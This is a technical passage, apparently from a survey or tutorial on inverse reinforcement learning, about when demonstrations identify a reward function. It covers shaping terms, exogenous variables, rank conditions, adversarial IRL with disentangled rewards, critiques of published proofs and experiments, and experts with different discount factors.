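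A delivery truck alternates between a depot and two customers, A and B. From the depot it can drive to either customer, and from either customer it must return to the depot. The customers are linked to each other because the truck can reach both in one step from the depot, but neither is linked to the depot. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward at the depot and subtracting 1 at both customers does not change the driver's choices.

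Deleting the depot from the features does not solve this. With one indicator for each customer, the indicators sum to 1 on every second step whatever the driver does, so demonstrations still determine only the difference between the two weights. If the driver could also wait at the depot, waiting would link the depot to the customers, and demonstrations would fix both weights.

### Which surviving terms the features can produce

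For linear rewards, a surviving potential matters only if its shaping term lies in the feature span. The rank test from the earlier section applies unchanged. Alternatively, the analyst can solve the equation above for the surviving potentials and then check which of their shaping terms lie in the span. This is often easier by hand, and it also shows which part of the problem keeps the weights from being fixed.

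On a grid where the agent can step to any neighbouring square or stay where it is, the only shaping terms that depend on the state alone are constants. When the features are indicators for road, grass and mud, and each square has one type of ground, demonstrations fix only the differences between the weights, as with the indicators for the two halves of the corridor. If the analyst drops the indicator for road, the other two cannot combine to give a nonzero constant, so demonstrations fully determine their weights, with road as the zero point.

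*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the rank condition held in a numerical check on a grid of 100 squares. The agent can move in four directions but cannot choose to stay, and with some probability it slips to a random neighbouring square. The slips follow the same distribution for every action, so they cancel in T_a − T_a₀ and cannot create new surviving potentials. The walls also help, because an agent that walks into one stays on its square, which links black squares to white ones and prevents the alternation of the chessboard example.

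### Weather and other exogenous variables

An exogenous variable is a part of the state that evolves independently of the agent's actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives customer demand, weather and stock prices as examples, and notes that such variables are common in economics and finance. Any function of an exogenous variable satisfies the condition, since no action affects the function's expected next value.

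Suppose the corridor has weather z, which is 1 on sunny days and −1 on rainy days, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The expected value of tomorrow's z is then 0.9z − 0.1z = 0.8z. With γ = 0.9, the potential Φ = z gives the shaping term

0.9·0.8z − z = −0.28z.

The weather feature z is itself a shaping term, with potential −z/0.28, or about −3.57z. The agent collects an expected discounted total of about 3.57z from this feature whatever it does, so any weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well. The same holds for any other function of the weather. Its potential is minus the function's expected discounted total, which depends only on today's weather.

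Gradient ascent from zero leaves this weight at exactly zero. An agent that hates rain and one that loves it behave identically in this corridor, so the zero is not evidence that the agent does not care about the weather, though an analyst could easily read it that way.

Demonstrations can fix the weight on a feature that combines position and weather. Suppose the analyst adds the product xz, which captures whether the agent values being far to the right more in the sun. Because the weather persists, the agent can respond to today's sun by moving right, and demonstrations fix the weights on x and xz. But if each day's weather were an independent coin flip, the agent would have to choose tomorrow's square with no information about tomorrow's weather. The expected value of tomorrow's xz would be zero on every square, so demonstrations could not fix the weight on xz, just as they cannot fix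 the weight on z.

Between these cases, demonstrations determine the weight in theory, but it can be hard to estimate. For an agent that sees sun today, standing one square further right from tomorrow on adds 2.57 to the expected discounted total of xz when the persistence is 0.8, but 0.047 when it is 0.05. At the lower persistence, the gain is about 55 times smaller, so the weight barely affects behaviour.

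*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves the corresponding result for training agents. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that the agent can affect, the equation for the optimal value splits in two, and any policy that is optimal for the part the agent can affect is optimal for the whole problem. An engineer can therefore delete the exogenous reward before training. The theorem covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, so a known deadline does not make an exogenous weight identifiable, although the deadline removes most other shaping directions. Adding more experts does not make the weight identifiable either, as a later section explains.

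The missing weight does not harm predictions as long as the agent cannot influence the variable, even if the climate changes, but it matters once the agent can. For example, an analyst who sets the weight on sunshine to zero will predict that a worker would give up nothing to move to a sunnier town, but the worker's logged behaviour in the old town is no evidence for that.

### Fewer controls than state variables

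Physical motion can leave the weights ambiguous without any exogenous variable. Take an object with position p and velocity v that follows p' = p + v and v' = v + a, where a is the force. The force changes the velocity immediately but affects the position only one step later. Next step's position is therefore already determined, and any function g of position is a surviving potential. Its shaping term is

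γg(p + v) − g(p),

a function of the current state.

With g(p) = p and γ = 0.9, this is −0.1p + 0.9v. This is the same shaping direction as for position and progress in the corridor, because velocity is the progress the object is about to make. An analyst who dropped progress to avoid the problem in the corridor would reintroduce it here by including velocity as a state feature.

Many independent potentials can survive. Suppose a car moves around a circular track with 100 positions and 5 possible velocities, and can change its velocity by at most 1 per step. From any state, all the possible next states share one position, so there are 100 linked groups, one for each position. A state-only reward has 500 values, and even unlimited demonstrations leave it with 100 degrees of freedom, one for each group.

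Most of this freedom disappears if the analyst gives position and velocity separate features. On a straight track, suppose the features can represent any function of p plus any function of v, but no products or other mixtures. The shaping term lies in their span only if g(p + v) is a function of p plus a function of v, which requires g to be a straight line. Apart from the constant, the only shaping direction left is −0.1p + 0.9v. A penalty on squared velocity therefore has a well-determined weight in this feature set. Adding pv to the features creates another shaping direction, because g(p) = p² gives the shaping term −0.1p² + 1.8pv + 0.9v².

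A more accurate simulation does not remove the ambiguity. If the force also moves the object within the same step, so that p' = p + v + a/2, the action influences both state variables. But the force cancels in p' − v'/2, which equals p + v/2, so using any function of p − v/2 as the potential still gives a shaping term that depends only on the state. For linear features, the direction that demonstrations cannot fix becomes −0.1p + 0.95v. In any linear system with fewer independent controls than state variables, some combination of the next state's variables does not depend on the current action. The quadratic potentials of this kind are those that satisfy PB = 0, the condition from the section on quadratic costs. They do not change the effort weights R, so removing effort from the features cannot eliminate them.

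### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

These results assume soft-optimal demonstrations. If the expert always takes the best action, state-only features leave much more undetermined. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on Ng and Russell's description of the state-only rewards that fit such an expert. In each state, the expert's action must lead to an expected next value at least as high as any other action's. Given the policy, each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the rewards that fit form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

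In the corridor, suppose the expert walks right from every square and stays at the end. Any reward that never decreases from left to right explains this behavior, including a reward of 1 on the last square alone and a reward of zero everywhere. If the features are position and an indicator for the last square, every pair of non-negative weights explains it. The demonstrations therefore do not fix the weights, even though the feature set contains no shaping direction.

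Amin and Singh separate two sources of this ambiguity. They treat constant shifts and positive rescaling of the reward, which leave optimal behaviour the same in every environment, as a choice of units. The rest arises because behaviour in one environment is not enough to tell the remaining rewards apart, and they propose to reduce it by observing the agent in other environments.

### Testing whether a state-only reward fits

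The restriction can also be too strong, since an agent that cares about its actions may behave in a way that no state-only reward explains. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues gives an exact test. It starts from their formula for all the rewards that fit a policy, one for each function v of the state, and requires the reward to be the same for every action. In the notation used above, a state-only reward exists if and only if some v satisfies

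(1/β)[log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀])

for every state and action. There are |S|(|A| − 1) equations that are not trivially true, and |S| unknowns, of which one only sets the level of v.

For the corridor, this means ten equations and four useful unknowns, so the policy must satisfy six conditions. Two come from the walls: pushing into a wall has the same result as staying, so an agent whose reward depends only on the state must do both equally often. The other four concern pairs of neighbouring squares. For example, the log-odds of moving right rather than staying on square 2 must be the negative of the log-odds of moving left rather than staying on square 3, because both depend only on the difference in v between the two squares. If the reward also includes a penalty c for effort, the two log-odds sum to −2βc instead of zero, so the condition fails and the size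 of the discrepancy gives c.

The test checks two assumptions together, that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent is soft-optimal, so a failure does not show which one is wrong. If the reward can also depend on the action, soft-optimality cannot be tested on one agent in one environment, because every policy that gives all actions positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

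When the test fails, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v, which makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible. For the vacuum cleaner, this gives the weights (2, −1, −1) on floor, leaving and returning, up to a constant. It would give the same weights if the true ones were the shaped set (1, 8, −10). This method is a normalisation with the same limits as those in the previous section.

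### A unique answer that is wrong

Many analysts fit a state-only reward without running the test. They still get a definite answer, which can be very precise with enough data. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if no reward in the chosen class makes the expert optimal, the standard min-max formulation of IRL returns the reward under which the expert is least suboptimal.

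Suppose the vacuum cleaner's true weights are (2, −1, −1), with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and the fitted reward's only feature is being on the floor. A robot with such a reward would go to the floor with the same probability from every state, so the fit can match the total time on the floor but not both action probabilities. The weight that matches the total is 3.30, compared with the true weight of 2. The table shows what the fitted reward predicts in the original home and in a home where each step of cleaning is worth half as much. In the second home, the true weight on floor is 1 and the analyst halves the fitted weight to 1.65.

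| Home | Probability | True robot | State-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Leaves the dock | 83% | 95% |
| Original | Stays on the floor | 97% | 95% |
| Cleaning worth half | Leaves the dock | 60% | 81% |

The fit attributes the robot's reluctance to return to the dock entirely to a reward for being on the floor, when part of it comes from a penalty for moving. The analyst could have detected this error with Theorem 5, because the log-odds of leaving the dock (1.55) and of returning (−3.55) sum to −2 instead of zero. Adding one feature for moves in either direction fixes the error without creating a shaping direction, as the rank test showed earlier. It is therefore enough to ban the combinations of action features that amount to shaping terms, rather than all action features.

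A state-only reward can also pass the test and be wrong. Suppose a courier chooses each day between a coast road, which leads to a port, and a hill road, which leads to a village. The courier enjoys the coast road, which is worth 1 per trip, and does not care where the day ends. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the courier takes the coast road 73% of the time from either place. A reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for each day that begins at the port predicts the same choices, because the discounted value of starting tomorrow there is 1. The port and the village are linked, so this is the only state-only reward that fits, up to a constant.

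Suppose the roads are rerouted so that the coast road leads to the village and the hill road to the port. The courier still takes the coast road 73% of the time, but the fitted reward predicts 27%. The original log could not have revealed the mistake, because the fitted reward and the courier's reward differ by a shaping term under the original roads, though not under the new ones. The test in Theorem 5 does not reveal it either, because it checks only whether a state-only explanation exists, and one does.

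Research on misspecification, meaning wrong assumptions in the model, suggests that such errors can be serious, but most of it concerns the behavioural model, which is the assumed link (such as soft-optimality) between an agent's reward and its actions. Skalse and Abate, who study errors in the behavioural model, argue that no realistic model of people will ever be entirely free of them. They also cite experiments by Chan and co-authors (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. In the robot and courier examples, the behavioural model is exactly right and the form of the reward is wrong, so these findings apply only by analogy.

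*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a closer parallel, in which a wrong assumption also produces a unique answer. Its experts share a reward but have different discount factors, which the analyst does not know. For every pair of discount factors tried in a toy problem with two experts, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced the experts' policies. About 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks, with an error above the study's threshold of 0.5.

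## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and disentangled rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined a state-only reward with a learned shaping term. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), is meant for simulated robots with unknown dynamics and too many states to list, so an analyst cannot build the matrices for the rank test. They wanted the reward to still produce good behaviour after the dynamics changed, for example after a robot lost the use of two legs.

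### The discriminator and its optimum

AIRL alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of the current policy π. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert has a fixed form,

D(s,a,s') = exp ψ(s,a,s') / (exp ψ(s,a,s') + π(a|s)),

where ψ is a learned score. In the second step, AIRL improves the policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to ψ(s,a,s') − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's own actions, −log π(a|s) is the entropy bonus, so this step trains a soft-optimal policy for the reward ψ, with β = 1.

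Suppose the policy ends up matching the expert. No classifier can then separate the two sets of transitions, and the best discriminator gives D = 1/2 everywhere. This requires exp ψ = π(a|s), so

ψ(s,a,s') = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the advantage function, which is the soft value of an action minus the soft value of the state. Kang points out that it contains no new information, because an analyst could estimate the same log-probabilities directly from the logged data.

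The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, since it is the member of Cao and colleagues' family with v = 0, but it doesn't adapt the policy to different dynamics. If the reward is log π(a|s), then V = 0 solves the soft value equation whatever the dynamics are, because the action probabilities sum to 1. The soft-optimal policy is therefore always π. Suppose someone swaps the vacuum cleaner's two commands, so that *stay* moves it and *move* leaves it where it is. Under this reward, the robot keeps issuing the old commands with the old probabilities and spends about 85% of its time on the dock.

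### Splitting the score

To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues give the score a structure:

ψ(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Both g and h are learned. The idea is that g will hold the reward and h will absorb any shaping.

The structure fits the advantage exactly when the true reward r depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic. In that case Q(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s'), so the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting g = r and h = V matches it. Fu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the dynamics described below, all other matches differ only by constants. In Kang's version of the proof, h = V + c and g = r + (1−γ)c, where (1−γ)c is the familiar constant shaping term.

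The result depends on g ignoring the action. If g can be any function of state and action, then for every h, the choice g(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s) gives the same score, where s' is the state that a leads to. The discriminator's output is then identical for all these pairs of g and h, so the shaping term alone does not remove the ambiguity.

### The linear version

With a linear reward, the score is w·f + γh(s') − h(s). If the features contain a shaping direction u with potential Φ, replacing w with w + cu and h with h − cΦ leaves the score unchanged on every transition. In the corridor, for example, weights (1, 0) on position and progress with h = V give the same score as weights (0, 9) with h = V − 10x.

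The scores over all states and actions are linear combinations of the columns of F and γP − E, the same matrices as in the rank test. For deterministic dynamics, the split into w and h is therefore unique exactly when the columns of [F | E − γP] are linearly independent. Learning h does not make the weights easier to identify for any feature set.

It can even move the weights further from their true values. The table shows where plain gradient training ends for the vacuum cleaner if all parameters start at zero, h has one value per state, and training converges to a policy that matches the expert's.

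| Procedure | Floor | Leaving | Returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Maximising the likelihood | 1.99 | −0.89 | −1.11 |
| AIRL with linear g | 1.22 | 6.01 | −8.01 |

As before, training from zero finds the shortest vector, which now includes both h and the weights. The true soft values are 17.4 on the dock and 20.3 on the floor. Reducing h on the floor to 12.5 shortens the combined vector, and the weights on leaving and returning change to compensate. The likelihood result is close to the truth only by luck, since each procedure would return the same weights as it does here if the true ones were (1, 8, −10). With a single feature for moves in either direction, the columns are independent and AIRL's only solution is the true one, with weights (2, −1) and h = V.

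### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward r' *disentangled* with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Their two main theorems concern true rewards that depend only on the state.

By Theorem 5.1, a learned state-only reward r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it produces the same soft-optimal policy as r in the training environment and that environment satisfies the decomposability condition. As the previous section explained, the two rewards can then differ only by the shaping term of a potential Φ whose expected next value is the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that all states the agent can reach in one step from a state s have the same potential.

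Decomposability requires all states to be linked in the sense of the previous section, so this equality holds across the whole environment. Φ is then constant, and r' equals r plus a constant, which does not change the optimal policy in a task that never terminates.

Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. The proof uses an example with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 for a step from A and −1 for a step from B. With γ = 1, shaping can move these rewards one step earlier, so that the agent gets 1 for taking a in S and −1 for taking b. Under these dynamics, both rewards favour a. If the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b to A, the shaped reward still favours a, so the agent keeps going to B and gets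 a true reward of −1 each time it leaves.

Theorem 5.2 is stated for rewards of the form r'(s,a,s'), which makes it too strong. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state, yet by the 1999 shaping theorem it has the same optimal policies as r under every dynamics. The theorem holds for rewards of the form r'(s,a), as in the example. This is because, when all actions have the same effect, a state-only reward makes every action equally likely, so r' can match it only if r' is also the same for every action.

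This is again the distinction between transition-level and expected shaping. So in theory, the whole score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) transfers as well as g alone if g has recovered the true reward.

### Where decomposability is not enough

The step in Theorem 5.1 from equal expectations to equal potentials is valid only if transitions are deterministic. The earlier example of the door and the lift is a counterexample with random outcomes, so Cao and colleagues also require the actions to be varied enough.

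The delivery truck from the previous section, whose depot was not linked to its two customers, shows that linking alone can mislead. Suppose the truck now fails to start on half the days, whatever the driver intends. From the depot, the truck may be at the depot or at a customer the next day, so all three places are linked and the environment is decomposable. But the driver has no new choices, and adding 0.45 to the reward at the depot and subtracting 0.55 at both customers still leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged.

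Fu and colleagues suggest that adding self-transitions to an environment where every state is reachable from every other satisfies their condition. The truck example shows that a random chance of staying put does not help. A reliable *stay* action does, even if other actions have random outcomes. The expected next potential under *stay* is Φ(s), so it must be Φ(s) under every other action too. At a state where Φ is largest, this is possible only if every possible next state has the same value. Repeating the argument from those states eventually covers every state, so Φ is constant.

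For random transitions, Kang's lecture note requires a completeness condition, which amounts to Cao and colleagues' Corollary 3 applied to the difference between AIRL's h and the true value function. Kang also requires coverage. If the agent starts in an entrance hall and can never return to it, adding the same number to g and h in the hall changes no score, because the hall is never a next state. The hall's reward is therefore undetermined, which matters if the agent can go back there in the new environment.

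### A bias under random transitions

Random transitions cause a second problem, specific to AIRL. At the optimum, the score must equal log π(a|s), which does not depend on the next state, but the score contains γh(s'), which does. Kang notes that there may be no g and h that satisfy the equation exactly, so AIRL can fail even if the demonstrations determine the reward.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in room A and 0 for each step in room B. From either room, it can aim for A or B, and it reaches the room it aimed for 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the soft-optimal agent aims for A with probability 63%. The two actions have different effects, so demonstrations determine the difference in reward between the rooms, and maximum likelihood would recover it with enough data.

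Suppose AIRL's policy has already matched this agent. The discriminator must fit log π(a|s) using the room where the agent ended up, which is a noisy sign of where it was aiming. The noise shrinks the fitted effect, as noise in a predictor does in ordinary regression. The best score in AIRL's class has a reward difference of about 0.34 instead of 1. A policy trained on that reward would aim for A only about 55% of the time, so the expert's policy is not a stable end point of training.

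Fu and colleagues recognise that when transitions are random, their score is only a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and co-authors that replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. This removes the mismatch, apart from errors in the model, but the completeness condition must still hold.

### A rank condition that averages over actions

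Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing decomposability with a condition from linear algebra,

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Here I is the identity matrix and P has one row per state. P(s'|s) is the probability of moving from s to s' when the agent follows the optimal policy, so it averages over the agent's actions. (In the rank test for features, by contrast, P has a separate row for each action.)

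In an environment with two states where every action moves the agent to the other state, P has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so P − I has rank 1 and the condition holds. But the choice of action has no effect, so a soft-optimal agent chooses uniformly at random whatever the state-only reward is, and demonstrations carry no information about the reward. The test in Corollary 3 gives the right answer because it compares actions, and T_a − T_a₀ is zero for every action, so its rank is 0 instead of 1.

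The error in Zhang and colleagues' proof comes from averaging over actions. They start from the correct equation, in which the change in reward b(s) equals γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s) for every action. Averaging over actions leaves one equation per state, (γP − I)Φ = b. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so every b has a matching Φ and the averaged equations don't rule out any reward. They conclude that Φ is constant by setting b to zero and letting γ approach 1, but b is the unknown that the proof is supposed to determine.

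Zhang and colleagues' counterexample to decomposability shows that P alone does not determine whether AIRL can recover the reward. It has three states. The agent stays forever in the first and third, and moves from the second to each of the three with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. They are right if every action in the second state leads to the same random mixture. But the same P also arises if the agent has three actions there, each leading reliably to a different state, and picks them equally often. The potential must then be constant, and the demonstrations show that the agent values the three states equally. The condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary.

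Zhang and colleagues remark that real environments satisfy their condition easily. That is true, and it is a reason not to rely on the condition. The rank is |S| − 1 whenever the agent's policy has only one group of states that it never leaves once inside. The corridor with weather has only one such group, but the weight on the weather is still undetermined.

### The 2018 experiments

In experiments presented at a conference in 2018, Fu and colleagues trained the experts on a known reward, hid that reward from the IRL methods, and averaged the continuous-control results over five runs.

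The first experiment used random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned 1 for each step from one particular state. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant. With a g that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and trained a policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random behaviour. They describe the transition matrices only as randomly drawn. If every entry is positive, Corollary 3 almost certainly holds, because three comparisons between actions in each of 16 states give 48 equations for 15 unknowns.

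In the second experiment, a point had to move through a small maze to a goal. The opening in the wall was on one side in the training maze and on the other in the test maze. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the test maze. The other methods followed the old path into the wall.

The third experiment used a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards during training. Two of its legs were then disabled and shrunk, and the table gives the scores on this disabled ant. GAIL is an earlier adversarial method that learns only a policy, and GAN-GCL is an earlier method related to AIRL whose discriminator scores whole trajectories.

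| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Policy transferred from GAIL | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its two hind legs, a gait the expert never showed. It still earned only about 41% of the return it earned when trained on the true reward. A state-only reward is evidently not sufficient, because GAN-GCL with the same restriction failed. GAN-GCL also imitated the expert poorly in the original environment, so it had little to transfer.

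The restriction lowers performance when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations on four standard tasks and tested it in the environment where it was trained.

| Task | AIRL, state-action reward | AIRL, state-only reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
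| Half-Cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

The loss is small on three tasks, but on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the state-only version scored less than half as much, possibly because the usual reward for this task includes a penalty for large motor forces, which no function of the state can represent. The usual ant reward has such a penalty too, so Theorem 5.1, which assumes a state-only true reward, may not strictly apply to the main transfer result.

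### Later tests

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) learn a state-only reward without a shaping network. Their method trains a soft-optimal policy on the current reward, compares how often the policy and the expert visit each state, and adjusts the reward to bring the two distributions closer. It needs the expert's states but not the actions. They claim that if the true reward depends only on the state, the method recovers it up to a constant and the learned reward works under any dynamics. They base this claim on Theorem 5.1, and it needs a condition on the training environment for the same reasons. For example, the method cannot recover the weight on the weather in the earlier corridor.

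On the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues report scores of 141.1 for f-IRL, 145.5 for an older maximum-entropy method with a state-only reward, and 130.3 for AIRL. If these differences are small relative to the variation between runs, the state-only restriction matters more than AIRL's architecture. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the scores for AIRL and the true reward match the 2018 figures to the decimal, which suggests that Ni and colleagues copied them instead of repeating the runs. They also report −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, which is the 2018 figure for the maze, not the ant.

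Ni and colleagues reimplemented AIRL for ordinary imitation using soft actor-critic (SAC), a training algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Despite what they call "tremendous tuning", their version reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on three other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also combined AIRL with SAC, but they updated the policy several times for each discriminator update and reported returns close to the expert's. This difference suggests that AIRL's failures often come from the training procedure.

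For transfer, Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with PPO, whose standard objective has no entropy bonus, and using SAC only in the new environment. They tested this method on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with legs twice the normal length. In all five cases, it performed almost as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

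Their explanation is that SAC leaves an extra term in the reward that depends on the old policy. The proof assumes different behavioural models for the expert, who maximises the plain return, and the learner, which also maximises entropy. If both are soft-optimal with the same β, the extra term appears on both sides and cancels. Another possible cause is that AIRL's policy reward already includes −log π(a|s), so SAC adds a second entropy bonus and trains a policy that is too random to match the expert.

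It is also unclear which reward Zhang and colleagues transferred. The printed algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D), which is zero everywhere once D = 1/2. If the experiments followed it literally, the good results would depend on the discriminator not having reached its optimum.

### Robots with fewer motors than state variables

Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy decomposability. The earlier example of an object pushed by a force gives reason to doubt that the ant environment does. The argument below is an inference from that example, and Fu and colleagues do not discuss it.

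States in which the object has different positions are never linked, because the force cannot affect the next position. The ant is similar, because each joint has an angle and a velocity but at most one motor. If the simulator updates velocities first and then moves the joints at the new velocities, the motors affect both the next angle and the next velocity, but the next angle minus the distance moved in the step still equals the current angle. The states then fall into separate groups, and decomposability fails. Simulators often run several small steps for each action, and forces that depend on the ant's posture could link the groups. But the links would come from small effects, so the demonstrations would give little information about the reward differences that depend on them.

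The continuous control experiments used a linear function for g and a small neural network for h. If the inputs to g include both angles and velocities, the weights of g have shaping directions like −0.1p + 0.9v for the pushed object, and demonstrations cannot fix the weights along those directions.

The learned reward worked on the disabled ant because disabling two legs changes the forces but not the relation between a joint's velocity and its next angle. For the pushed object, every undetermined part of a state-only reward has the form γφ(p + v) − φ(p) for some function φ. This remains a shaping term in any environment where the next position is p + v, even if the forces change. The learned reward is therefore disentangled with respect to all dynamics that keep this relation. This set is smaller than the one in Theorem 5.1 but includes changes like the ant's.

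Changing how position depends on velocity would expose the ambiguity. Suppose new gears double the distance the object travels, so that its next position is p + 2v. The shaping term for Φ = p is now −0.1p + 1.8v. If the learned reward still contains the old term, −0.1p + 0.9v, this equals the new shaping term minus 0.9v. The difference acts as a penalty of 0.9 on each unit of velocity, so an agent trained on the learned reward will move more slowly than one trained on the true reward.

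## Evidence from another discount factor, other dynamics or a known end date

In the gears example, a reward that fitted the original machine no longer fitted once the position depended on velocity in a new way. If the analyst can log the expert before and after such a change, the second log may rule out some weights that explain the first. How much it helps depends on what changed and on which features the analyst chose.

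### Which changes separate the explanations

If the corridor is long enough that the walls don't matter, three explanations fit the log of an agent that heads right at γ = 0.9: a weight of 1 on position, 9 on progress, or 9 on the commanded move. The table shows the gain each one implies from a single command to move right instead of staying, before subtracting the effort.

| Setting | Position, weight 1 | Progress, weight 9 | Commanded move, weight 9 |
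|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, every move succeeds | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| γ = 0.9, half the moves fail | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| γ = 0.5, every move succeeds | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The slippery floor distinguishes the commanded-move explanation from the position and progress explanations. No floor at γ = 0.9 can distinguish those two from each other, because 0.9x' − x is a combination of their features on every transition. Transition-level shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, but only while γ stays the same.

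At γ = 0.5, the progress weight of 9 acts like a position weight of 9 instead of 1, so the agent will put up to nine times as much effort into a step. If a step takes 3 units of effort, an agent rewarded for position stays where it is, while one rewarded for progress walks to the end of the corridor. An analyst who has only the log from γ = 0.9 cannot tell which a less patient agent would do.

With logs from both agents, the analyst can determine the weights. The shaping direction for position and progress is (−0.1, 0.9) at γ = 0.9 and (−0.5, 0.5) at γ = 0.5. Each log confines the weights to a line, and the lines are not parallel, so they meet at one point. Similarly, the analyst can separate the hotel chain's fixed cost, entry cost and scrap value with data from two chains that discount the future at different known rates, but never with data from towns with different demand alone.

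### Two agents with the same reward

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Each agent's policy leaves a family of possible rewards, and the analyst wants the rewards that belong to both families. Any two of these differ by a term that is expected shaping in both settings:

γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s')|s,a] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s')|s,a] − Φ₂(s) for every state and action.

The subscripts mark the two settings, and the potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ may differ. Constant potentials always solve the equation. If it has no other solutions, Cao and colleagues call the pair of settings *value-distinguishing*, and by their Theorem 2 at most one reward, up to a constant, explains both agents. There may be none if the agents have different rewards.

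The definition is hard to check as it stands. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Rolland and four co-authors replace it with an equivalent rank condition. With the matrices E and P from the earlier test, one P for each setting, their Theorem 3 requires

rank[E − γ₁P₁ | E − γ₂P₂] = 2|S| − 1.

The matrix has 2|S| columns, but its rank is at most 2|S| − 1 because adding a constant to the reward changes neither agent's behaviour. If the rank is lower, 2|S| minus the rank is the number of independent changes to the reward that neither agent's behaviour can reveal, including the constant. To find the reward, the analyst uses the logarithm of the ratio between the agents' action probabilities to set up linear equations, solves them for the two value functions, and substitutes either one into that agent's reward formula. The paper's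 pseudo-code needs two corrections. It inverts a matrix that is singular because of the constant, so it should use a pseudo-inverse, and its last line reverses the sign of the value terms.

Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed the test, with the required rank of 2·18 − 1 = 35. Each environment has 90 equations, so the two policies must also satisfy 90 − 35 = 55 conditions before any shared reward can fit them. An analyst can check these conditions to test the assumption that the agents have the same reward. Cao and colleagues had earlier repeated their random-environment experiment with a second agent, whose discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.95. The fit recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about ten times smaller than with one agent.

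The rank is less reliable when the analyst estimates the dynamics from data, because small errors tend to raise it. For example, estimated transitions will make tomorrow's weather appear to depend slightly on today's action, and the test then passes when it should fail. Rolland and colleagues give a safer rule for when every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth in the spectral norm, which measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector. The condition then holds for the true matrices whenever the second smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025, and the test is inconclusive if the singular value is smaller.

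Both theorems assume a reward r(s,a) that takes the same values in the two settings. An agent that values actual progress breaks this assumption if the two floors have different failure rates, since a command then yields different expected progress on each. The analyst would not notice, because a weight of 1 on position predicts the same behaviour on both floors as a weight of 9 on progress, so the fit returns position as the only answer. That answer predicts behaviour correctly on any other floor, but not if the discount factor changes.

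### When a second discount factor is not enough

For agents that share their dynamics and differ only in γ, Rolland and colleagues' Corollary 5 requires only that the stacked differences T_a − T_a₀ between the actions' transition matrices have rank |S| − 1. This is the earlier condition for a single agent's behaviour to fix a state-only reward, so a second discount factor fixes a reward over states and actions in exactly the same environments.

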